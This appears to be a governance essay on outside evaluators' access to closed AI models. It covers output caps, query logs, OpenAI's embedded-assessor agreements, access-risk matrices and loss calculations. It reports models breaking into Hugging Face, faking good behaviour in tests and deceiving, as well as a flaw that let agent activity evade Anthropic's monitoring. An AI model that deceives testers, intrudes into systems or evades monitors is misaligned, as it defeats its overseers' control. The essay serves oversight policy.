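Evaluators can also trigger Anthropic's detection systems, which look for very large numbers of repetitive prompts about a narrow ability. Benchmarks fit that pattern. An evaluator who asks 3,000 questions 50 times each, to measure how much the answers vary, sends 150,000 prompts, about as many as the DeepSeek campaign. 许 reports that Anthropic's blocking software wrongly stops fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, but the rate is probably higher for people who study a model's reasoning. Accounts that repeatedly trigger the software face tighter limits, and since September 2026 Anthropic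 has charged for many blocked requests.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter a model's answers when they suspect copying. This is more troubling than an open refusal, because an evaluator who is refused at least knows that something is wrong. If a developer mistook an evaluator for a copier, the evaluator could unknowingly publish results about a deliberately degraded model.

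Developers can avoid this by registering evaluators' accounts and exempting them. That requires vetting, at least of applicants' identities. Anthropic says fraudsters have often exploited its programmes for security research, education and start-ups. Registration also lets developers see which queries are tests, so a dishonest developer could give those accounts a better-behaved model. Evaluators can check for this by repeating some questions through an ordinary account.

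### A cap of 100 megabytes a day

Query logs help against attempts to imitate a model, because imitation takes many queries. A limit on outgoing data is more useful against theft of the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. If only 100 megabytes may leave the developer's environment each day, removing a full copy takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

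The cap has to apply to all researchers combined. If 100 researchers each had their own allowance, a thief who obtained all their logins could finish copying the weights in 100 days. The cap also has to suit the model's size, since a small model with 7 billion weights could be stolen in 70 days. Finally, it has to cover every route by which data can leave, including removable media, which the NSA found hard to control.

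The same cap does little to prevent distillation because text is so compact. If each answer is 8 kilobytes, 150,000 answers total 1.2 gigabytes, which a user could extract in 12 days without exceeding the cap.

However, the cap severely limits honest research on internals. Suppose the model has 100 layers, and each produces 16,384 two-byte values for every token (a word or word fragment). The full activations for one token then take up 100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 3.3 megabytes. At that size, the cap allows activations for about 30 tokens a day, or a sentence or two of text.

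Researchers can get much more useful data under the cap by choosing what to export. One layer's activations come to about 33 kilobytes per token, so the cap allows roughly 3,000 tokens' worth a day. If a researcher instead exports that layer's average over each transcript, 3,000 transcripts fit into 98 megabytes. Goyal and colleagues used that many transcripts to train their better lie detectors, although a detector trained on averages might do worse. A simple probe trained inside the environment, with one two-byte number for each activation in the layer, takes up only 33 kilobytes.

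Computing summaries inside the environment therefore removes most of the difficulty for a researcher who knows what to measure. The environment can also store the raw activations for later. Activations for ten million tokens would fill about 33 terabytes, which a large developer can easily provide. But researchers still depend on the developer for computing power and software, and they lose the stored files when their access ends. Another laboratory also cannot check the work without access of its own.

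An output cap also makes it harder to reconstruct the weights from activations, which Bucknall and Trager think would otherwise be fairly easy for someone with comprehensive access. Recovering a trillion unrelated weights requires roughly a trillion numbers' worth of data, whether or not that data is activations. A crude approximation might require much less, so the developer should still restrict which activations researchers can export.

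### Who reads the evaluator's questions

Developers can use query logs to spot misuse, but they can also read an evaluator's secret test questions in those logs. An enclave can hide the questions from the developer, but many evaluations will run without one.

One compromise is to log only the account, time and size of each request, but this would lose evidence of what users are doing. In the copying campaigns that Anthropic uncovered, the company identified the culprits largely from network addresses, payments and other details outside the text, but it recognised the copying partly from the structure and subject of the prompts. A developer already knows who its vetted evaluators are, but it would need the text of their requests to tell whether someone on the team is collecting working cyberattacks.

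Software could instead scan each prompt and store the text only of prompts it flags. This would keep a test of sycophancy or political bias secret quite well. It would fail for a test about biological weapons, because the software would flag nearly every question, and those are often the questions the evaluator most wants to keep secret.

For such tests, someone other than the developer should hold the log. GovAI suggested that a neutral third party could decide which uses of a model to permit, and Bucknall and Trager proposed an independent organisation as an intermediary between developers and researchers. Such a body could also keep the log and investigate alarms. It would need staff who understand the models, and it would become a tempting target because it would hold many evaluators' secret questions in one place.

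### Critics on the record

Logging may also discourage critical research. A developer that reads the queries might foresee an embarrassing result and close the researcher's account, or prepare a rebuttal before the research is finished. Even if the developer never did either, researchers might avoid certain questions for fear that it would.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and projects that people quietly drop leave few traces. It is plausible, though, because Bucknall and Trager's interviewees already chose projects according to the access they could get, and the fear of losing access could influence them in the same way. The effect is probably strongest for deep access, since a researcher who needs a closed model's activations has to ask the one company that can provide them. Someone who only needs to send prompts can use an ordinary paid account and look like any other customer.

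The objection is a good reason to restrict who reads the logs and what they may do with them. A developer can confine the records to a small security team, forbid that team from sharing them with the people who manage the company's reputation, and log each time someone opens them. It can also give up its power to end a research project unilaterally. Bucknall and Trager suggested that a board independent of the company's own research could decide who gets access. The same board could approve any permanent withdrawal of access, while the developer kept the right to suspend an account for a day or two in an emergency.

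Logs can also benefit researchers. When the FBI was looking for the anthrax mailer, records of who could enter which rooms helped clear Steven Hatfill. If a model's weights leaked, a complete log could help clear an honest evaluator whose strong opinions had made them an obvious suspect. It could also settle a dispute about what the model had answered, if the evaluator or a third party held a copy that the developer could not alter.

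## OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company under agreed terms. They can study how the company trains, monitors and uses its models internally, which researchers who use a model through an interface learn little about. The clearest current example is OpenAI's agreements with four groups in November 2026. The agreements combine vetting and technical controls with rules about whom the assessors may talk to and what they may publish.

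### From promise to pilot

METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, had already made two short visits to developers. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In July and August, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. There was also so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

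After the Hugging Face incident became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Ten days later OpenAI published its plans for outside assessment. They centre on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff kept to its conditions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

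In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, Apollo Research called for "employee-equivalent access" rather than selected access. It argued that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research described its own terms in the November agreement as "scoped rules of access".

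OpenAI presented the four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company did not mention Altman's pledge.

### What each group will do

| Group | Task | Announced access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety training and controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems, and some researchers |
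| Goodfire, a company that studies how models work inside | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions | Samples of saved versions, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, their unedited reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |

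Apollo Research's six people will do 24 person-months of work if they all stay full-time for the four months. METR's visit to Anthropic took three weeks of one person's time. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says both organizations intend to follow this with a more complete assessment in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, and has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring as well.

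Goodfire's task is the only one of the four that OpenAI describes as centred on internals. White-box access to closed models was still largely untried at the start of the year, so Goodfire's work could be an important change. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

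Apollo Research had asked for access to activations and a way to steer them. Mowshowitz quotes a description of Apollo's first stage that mentions neither, but it includes tools and computing power for independent tests, which might allow some of this work. None of the announced terms lets any group take away a copy of the weights.

### Sorting the terms

Besides vetting and technical controls, the terms include limits on what assessors may hear from staff or tell the public, which can be called information controls. A few other terms limit what OpenAI can do to the assessors.

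| Term | Kind |
|---|---|
| OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team | Vetting |
| Assessors disclose conflicts of interest | Vetting |
| Assessors work on site, in a secure environment | Technical control |
| Assessors reach only agreed models and records | Technical control |
| Cooling-off periods restrict where assessors may work next | Control over information |
| Apollo Research may speak freely only with pre-approved employees | Control over information |
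| Assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages | Control over information, enforced technically |
| Apollo Research needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say | Control over information |
| OpenAI may request redactions | Control over information |
| Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | Control over information |
| OpenAI gets time to fix problems before publication | Control over information |
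| Assessors may explain how restrictions affected their work | Limit on OpenAI |
| Transluce may take disputes to a board committee | Limit on OpenAI |

The on-site environment offers the best protection against theft. Remote evaluators usually need login details that work over the internet, and someone can steal or share those, as apparently happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. Similarly, lawyers in American patent cases inspect an opponent's source code on the owner's secured computers, cannot take copies, and have every inspection logged. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room with read-only access to a bank's systems.

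Transluce can also run some of its own tools and tests on OpenAI's models. This makes the assessment more independent, since OpenAI's tools might miss the same problems that its tests miss. OpenAI also has to check or isolate the outside code, which could leak data as easily as a person could.

Working on site can expose assessors to more informal information, such as overheard conversations and engineers' unwritten habits. Limits on outgoing data don't stop assessors from leaving with what they remember, so a cooling-off period is meant to delay them from taking it to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that a strict cooling-off period could make an assessor less of a risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

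Cooling-off periods can also protect assessors' independence. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised, because an examiner who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient. A rule against joining OpenAI's competitors would not reduce that incentive for assessors who may want to work for OpenAI, so they need a rule that covers jobs at OpenAI itself.

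### When a security rule hides a finding

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo Research has agreed to similar terms for its two reports. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove material just because it is unfavourable, but can ask it to remove the confidential evidence behind an unfavourable conclusion.

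In practice these may be hard to separate. One of Apollo Research's questions is whether training rewards models for undermining safeguards. If it does, the best evidence would be the training tasks and the scores the model received for its answers, which are also what a competitor would most like to see. OpenAI could have a genuine commercial reason to withhold them, and readers would then have an alarming claim with little to support it.

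The assessors negotiated a partial remedy. Apollo Research can explain how redactions affected its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. Transluce will list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. These rights discourage OpenAI from censoring a report heavily, because readers would know, but readers still can't check a finding whose evidence is missing.

The restriction on internal-only models is more serious. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so the public already has reason to worry about models that OpenAI has not released. If Transluce found that one of OpenAI's internal-only models deceived people, it could not publish the result, though it could say that restrictions had affected its conclusions. OpenAI has understandable reasons for the rule, since competitors can learn what is coming from results on an unreleased model. But it could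 have protected most of that commercial interest by asking for a delay until release or for a fixed number of months.

Delaying publication is also the better way to handle most security flaws. If an assessor discovers how an AI agent can escape monitoring, publishing the method before OpenAI repairs the monitor could help someone exploit the flaw. After the repair, keeping the method secret protects much less.

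Transluce takes disagreements over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI. If they remain unresolved, it can take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, including results on the internal-only model, so at least one body with some independence from management will see them. But the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, and the public has to trust it to act.

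Developers take a legal risk by inviting assessors in. Charnock and colleagues mention that a federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An assessor's notes could become evidence against OpenAI in the same way, while a company that never invited assessors would have no such notes. The researchers therefore suggest several protections, including exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before anyone publishes findings. Exit clauses go too far, because a developer could use one whenever the results looked bad, and the public might never learn that the results existed. Transluce's published terms contain no such clause.

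### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on Apollo Research's pre-approved list approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that assessors learn from interviews what they have missed. She also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI staff's Slack messages.

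OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

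Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, which is strong evidence that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise. The pilot still has some value. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI fell short of the promise, but he welcomes the choice of groups and the investigations they will carry out.

The pre-approval rule is the more damaging of the two restrictions Von Arx described. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell on-site assessors about concerns they haven't raised with management. Such an employee will probably keep quiet if the assessor has to tell OpenAI about the contact. Without the rule, OpenAI could still protect its secrets by training assessors to stop conversations that stray into unrelated technology.

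Slack is a harder case because full access would let assessors read about products, staff and lawsuits that have nothing to do with safety. The Teixeira case showed the risk of letting people browse far beyond their work. But an engineer's hurried message about a model that has just misbehaved may be more candid than any document prepared for an assessor. OpenAI could give assessors read-only access to the channels where staff discuss the training run under review, and log every search. This would provide much of the benefit without opening the rest of Slack.

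### What is known of Anthropic's programme

Less is public about the terms of Anthropic's programme than about OpenAI's, but Amodei has committed to an ongoing arrangement. That would be an improvement on a pilot with an end date, because a model can change considerably in four months of training and an assessor who has left cannot check whether a fix still works. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

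The March pilot remains the best evidence of what an embedded assessor at Anthropic can find. METR's staff member discovered several weaknesses the company had not known about. In one case, changing one setting made Anthropic's software misidentify the activity of its internal agents, so the monitoring system was much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider sending prompts through an interface would have had almost no chance of finding it.

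The pilot covered only some of the monitoring systems, and a visit by one person is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a large permanent team. It is also unclear which evaluators Anthropic will accept under its pledge, since it refused in September to submit a model to Britain's AI safety institute.

### Who chooses the assessors

OpenAI chose the four groups, and it must approve each member of Transluce's team. It can screen them for security and confidentiality problems and for conflicts of interest. Approving individuals is normal even in strict inspection systems. A country can refuse a particular inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets. But the country cannot choose a different agency, whereas OpenAI could have chosen different assessors or none.

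Two of the groups have limited their financial conflicts of interest. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, and OpenAI is covering only computing, equipment and workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models.

Unpaid assessors may still fear that they won't be invited back if they write a harsh report. Transluce plans another assessment with OpenAI, but the two have not finalised the terms. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments of new models since August 2024, including 12 of OpenAI's models. Without OpenAI's cooperation, Apollo Research would lose a large part of its work.

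There is no sign that this has made Apollo Research timid. It reported that OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes faked good behaviour during tests and that GPT-5 deceived in some scenarios, and it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its more recent verdicts on OpenAI's models are mostly reassuring. That could simply be because there was less to report, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether Apollo slightly softened its wording.

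According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a possible future sale would still give Goodfire a reason to keep a buyer happy. A conflict disclosure should cover this kind of connection.

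METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so METR did not need permission. Keeping weights closed protects the public from misuse but also lets the developer decide who may examine the model.

Few groups are qualified, which limits OpenAI's ability to choose a friendly one, and the four it chose are well regarded. An independent body could reduce the conflict of interest further by drawing up the list of eligible assessors and leaving OpenAI the right to reject individuals for stated security reasons. Otherwise it could be hard to tell whether OpenAI rejected someone for being a security risk or for holding inconvenient opinions.

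### Three dismissals over confidential information

Six weeks before OpenAI announced the agreements, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired three members of its safety team. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

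On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired the researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what they had shared. The researchers had already published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, saying they feared that the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

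ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives more of the researchers' side. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

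The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still share something with it without permission, or remove every detail they consider sensitive but leave in one that their employer considers sensitive. Without seeing the messages and the policy, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a real breach, an honest mistake or unwelcome candour.

The researchers defected, as Snowden did, if they knowingly broke the terms of their access, but they were doing their jobs if they stayed within their instructions. OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the alleged breach, decided that it had happened and imposed the penalty. Jack Teixeira's case, by contrast, went before a judge, on evidence that outsiders could read. A developer can dismiss someone for betraying its trust without having to prove the case to anyone, at least at the time.

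This matters for vetting because a dismissal goes on a person's record. The next developer to consider Korbak, Wang or Balesni for deep access may treat a "breach of trust" as a serious warning sign, even though it knows no more about what happened than the public does. A researcher who told an approved investigator too much about a safety failure would look the same on record as one who sold secrets to a competitor.

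OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* urges staff to speak up about serious safety risks, and has sections on non-retaliation and on reporting outside the company. But a policy can protect employees for raising a concern without protecting them from punishment for how they handled the evidence. Safety researchers' evidence is often confidential, so they need to know beforehand which documents they may show to whom.

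A pre-approved list could help with that, although it would make conversations less candid. If OpenAI had told Korbak in writing which subjects he could discuss with METR, there would have been much less to argue about. For the embedded assessments, OpenAI could publish a rule that any employee may answer an assessor's questions about the models under review, except on a few named subjects. It could also let an arbitrator accepted by both sides examine the messages before OpenAI dismisses anyone for breaking the rule.

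## Which depth of access needs which safeguard

OpenAI negotiated separate terms with different groups of assessors. A developer that receives many requests needs a more general way to decide which safeguards each one requires. One starting point is the Access–Risk Matrix in Hurel and colleagues' May 2026 report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI). It lists the kinds of access an outside evaluator might have to a closed model and rates how much each contributes to eight dangers.

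### RUSI's ratings

Hurel and colleagues developed the matrix through three online workshops in late 2025 and consultations with individual experts. The 39 participants included evaluators, security specialists, policy researchers and staff of AI developers. Google, which supported the project, develops closed models and so has an interest in how dangerous people think outside access is. But Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions, so there is no obvious sign that the funding pushed them towards secrecy.

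A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means the access helps significantly, and "low" means it helps only slightly or indirectly.

| Danger | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals | Access to the computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rebuilding it from knowledge of how it works | Low | Medium | Not rated | Low |
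| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Bypassing its safety training | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Using it to cause real-world harm | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access that outlives its purpose | Medium | Not rated | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues call these expert judgements "merely indicative". They drew on published research and reported incidents, but nobody has enough records of evaluators' access to calculate how often each danger occurs. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a similar matrix from the Institute for Security and Technology, also relies on working groups, a survey and interviews.

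The ratings describe how much the access helps an attacker, not how much damage the attack does. Sending queries and reading internals each have a "high" in the table. But a developer can often block a new way around its safety training within days, while it can never recall stolen weights. So counting the "highs" in each column is a poor way to rank the kinds of access.

The matrix also treats reading activations and reading weights as one kind of access. A researcher who records one layer's activations through an interface gets the same "high" rating for theft as one who downloads the whole model. The distinction between these two kinds of access is the most important one for a developer to restore when choosing safeguards.

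Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, because an attacker could plant a hidden fault that affects everyone who later uses the model. But if a researcher alters a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards, no customer uses the altered version.

### RUSI's list of measures

Hurel and colleagues also list measures against most of these dangers and sort them into technical, procedural and contractual ones. The technical measures include enclaves, interfaces limited to the agreed task, isolated environments for fine-tuning, hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically. The procedural ones include screening evaluators' staff, reviewing session logs and following a checklist to close accounts when the work ends. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data, report breaches and refrain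 from training an imitation of the model on its answers.

The developer is responsible for all the technical measures. It shares responsibility with the evaluator for all the contractual measures and nearly all the procedural ones.

Two of the ideas deserve wider use. One is to assess an evaluator's computer security, as well as its staff, before granting access. The other is a contract that requires evaluators to tell the developer about a dangerous model ability within a set number of hours, combined with legal protection for research done in good faith. Evaluators are more likely to report quickly if they know the developer will not sue them over how they found the problem.

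The list has no entry for tampering, the main reason for treating changes to internals as so risky. Isolated fine-tuning, which Hurel and colleagues list as a safeguard against attempts to bypass safety training, would cover much of that risk. They also do not rank the measures or estimate how much research each one would prevent, so a cautious developer could adopt the whole list and leave evaluators able to do very little.

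### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to test them for dangerous capabilities. Developers that sign the Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safety measures.

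Hurel and colleagues point out that the code does not define what appropriate access means in practice. A developer could sincerely conclude that prompting a model is enough for a test that an evaluator thinks requires access to its activations. After experts met at a RUSI event in May, RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reported that there was still no shared working definition of access, risk or suitable safeguards.

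The code at least puts some pressure on developers to open their models. It would put more pressure on them if it listed the shallowest access that makes each type of test informative. Evaluators would then know what to request, and a developer that offered less would have to explain why.

### How the US chooses trusted partners

American policy focuses more on who gets early access. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure. But the order does not define a trusted partner, as the legal publication Just Security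 points out.

The government's role in the first selections was unclear. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI's announcement described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that officials saw a list. OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch less than two weeks later.

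Officials finished the detailed framework in August. It was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). Most of what is known comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the government's review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) takes this to mean that even the developer's own staff would have restricted use of the model.

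If these reports are accurate, the government has specified technical controls for its own review but relies on vetting by unpublished criteria for everyone who gets access afterward. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, warns that an administration could secretly give one political party's national committee access before an election and exclude the other's. The example is hypothetical, and the think tank is a firm critic of the president, but the concern applies to any administration because nobody can check a selection for bias without knowing its criteria.

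The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the standards agency NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a hospital network or a water company could see whether it qualifies. Publishing the criteria would reveal little to an attacker, because the sensitive details concern the models' hacking abilities.

The scheme might still leave out safety researchers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments, for independent evaluators and for people who defend computer networks, and says the order deals with the first. The order's trusted partners seem to be mainly network defenders. An evaluator who wants to study a model's activations needs a different kind of access from a bank that wants to find flaws in its own software, and a single list of trusted organisations suits neither very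 well.

### An illustrative calculation

The matrix and the official rules don't help a developer choose between better screening and a better technical control, but a rough calculation can show what the choice depends on. The expected loss from a group is about the number of people, times the chance that each defects, times the damage a defector could do. Suppose 100 researchers have deep access, each has a 0.1% chance of defecting, and a complete leak would do $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is 100 × 0.001 × $1 billion, or $100 million.

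A screen that catches 80% of would-be defectors leaves 20% of the loss they would cause. The reduction is slightly smaller if the developer fills the rejected applicants' places from the same pool.

Suppose the developer uses an enclave without the screen. In 5% of cases, the defector defeats the enclave and takes everything. In the other 95%, they smuggle out information worth 1% of the model. The remaining share of the loss is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0595.

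| Safeguards | Expected loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | None |
| Screen | $20 million | 5-fold |
| Enclave | $5.95 million | 17-fold |
| Both, if their failures are independent | $1.19 million | 84-fold |
| Both, if everyone who can defeat the enclave also passes the screen | $5.15 million | 19-fold |

The last two rows differ so much because the defectors who pass a screen may also be the most capable attackers. An intelligence service could give a recruit both a clean record and a working method of attack. Out of every 100 would-be defectors, this screen misses 20, and 5 can defeat the enclave. If all 5 are among the 20, screening barely improves on the enclave alone.

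If the screen instead caught all 5, the two safeguards together would cut the loss 500-fold. A developer should therefore aim its most expensive checks at applicants with the skill or backing to break its controls, and spend less on finding careless people whom the controls would stop anyway.

Every number here is invented, and the enclave's advantage depends on how often it fails. At a failure rate above about 19%, it would reduce losses less than the screen does. Failures account for $5 million of the $5.95 million in losses that remain with the enclave in place. Halving the failure rate would save about $2.5 million, while eliminating the small leaks would save less than $1 million. A developer with a limited budget should spend more of it on attacking its own enclave to find weaknesses than on trimming the last few kilobytes from researchers' results.

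The calculation also leaves out people who never applied for access. If thieves with stolen credentials caused half of a $100 million expected loss, the screen would only reduce the total to $60 million, because it would not stop them. The enclave would still reduce the total to about $6 million if it worked as well against thieves as against researchers.

### Someone has to run the controls

Technical controls need administrators, and a systems administrator who defects, as Snowden did, may be able to switch them off. In the matrix, access to the computing infrastructure is rated high for both stolen credentials and access that persists too long, and Hurel and colleagues describe this as the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke.

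If five administrators can bypass the enclave and each has the same 0.1% chance of defecting as a researcher, they add $5 million to the expected loss, almost as much as all 100 researchers behind the enclave. The total is then $10.95 million, so the enclave reduces the expected loss about ninefold instead of 17-fold.

This is a serious objection to the view that technical controls make trust unnecessary. It is a weaker argument against using those controls to admit outside researchers, because some of a developer's employees can already reach its weights. Most of that $5 million would be at risk even if the developer admitted no outside researchers.

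A group of five is also much easier to protect against than a group of 105. The developer can afford to investigate each administrator thoroughly, check on them regularly and pay them well. It can require two administrators to approve any change to the controls, and send the record of each change to a team that the administrators do not manage. Thorough vetting is a better use of money here than anywhere else, because each administrator could do great damage and there are few to vet.

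### Research that must change or hold the weights

Some researchers need to alter a model, for instance to see whether fine-tuning brings back a hidden ability. They can usually do this on the developer's servers. The developer makes a copy for the project, cuts it off from the internet and from the systems that serve customers, and deletes it at the end.

The model that remains may no longer refuse dangerous requests. Deleting it later does not erase a working cyberattack that someone has already copied from its answers. Preventing misuse therefore depends more on vetting researchers, and on having a reviewer read the logs while the project is still running.

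The need to hold a copy of the model is harder to meet. A researcher may want to try a method that no interface supports, repeat an experiment years later, or check that the developer is not supplying a specially well-behaved version. A secure room on the developer's premises helps with unsupported methods, and an independent body could keep an archived copy for repeat experiments. Neither makes the researcher fully independent of the developer or the archive.

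Open-weight models are the best alternative to closed-model access. Some projects in 2023 needed abilities that open models lacked, but the best open models are now much closer to closed ones, so fewer projects should have this problem. A researcher can develop a method on an open model without restrictions, then ask for limited access to a closed model to test whether the result holds.

Some studies will still be impossible, particularly those of a fault found only in the newest closed model. A developer that refuses to hand over the weights should admit that its refusal prevents these studies.

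### One flaw exposes every user

A mistake in vetting usually admits one bad researcher, but a flaw in a shared interface is open to all 100 researchers at once, and to anyone who has stolen a login. The average loss may be the same, but losses from an interface flaw come together. A developer might go years without trouble and then find that several people had been exploiting the same flaw.

A flaw in an interface might let researchers obtain the weights, but handing out copies gives the weights to every researcher from the first day. A developer can also pay people to attack an interface and then repair the flaws they find, but it cannot test a researcher's loyalty this way.

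The sensible response is to use controls that are unlikely to fail together. Suppose the developer adds a limit on outgoing data, enforced on separate equipment by a different team, and the limit fails in one in ten of the cases where the enclave fails. If a defector can take only 1% of the model's value when either control holds, the remaining share of the loss is 0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0.01, or about 0.015, a 67-fold reduction without any screening. Two controls that share a chip or an administrator would reduce the loss much less, because one attack might defeat both.

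### When open models are months behind

A leak matters less if anyone can soon download an equally capable model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

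Suppose, based on these estimates, that open models catch up six months after the closed model's release, and that the damage from stolen weights builds up steadily until then. A theft on release day does the full $1 billion of damage, and a theft three months later does half as much. Waiting three months before admitting researchers would therefore only halve the expected loss. That is a smaller reduction than the illustrative screen achieves, and the wait would rule out testing before release.

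The gap also understates what some thieves could gain. Raschka compared public models, but developers have stronger unreleased models, which embedded assessors may work with. A few months can also matter a great deal in cybersecurity, which is why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. A competitor who studied stolen weights might also learn how to build the next model.

Still, the objection is right that the danger shrinks with time. Controls on closed models can delay the spread of an ability, but they cannot keep it scarce once an open model has it. The American framework excludes open models. Nolan notes that it would miss the Chinese releases that most worry US officials, which keep coming close to the best American models.

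Developers should relax their safeguards as a model ages. Once open models clearly surpass an old closed model, its developer could give the weights to researchers after checking their identities, with little added danger to the public. The developer would still have to consider what the model's design might reveal to competitors. Setting a fixed date to review the restrictions would help, since developers have no commercial reason to revisit them.

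### Matching the safeguard to the access

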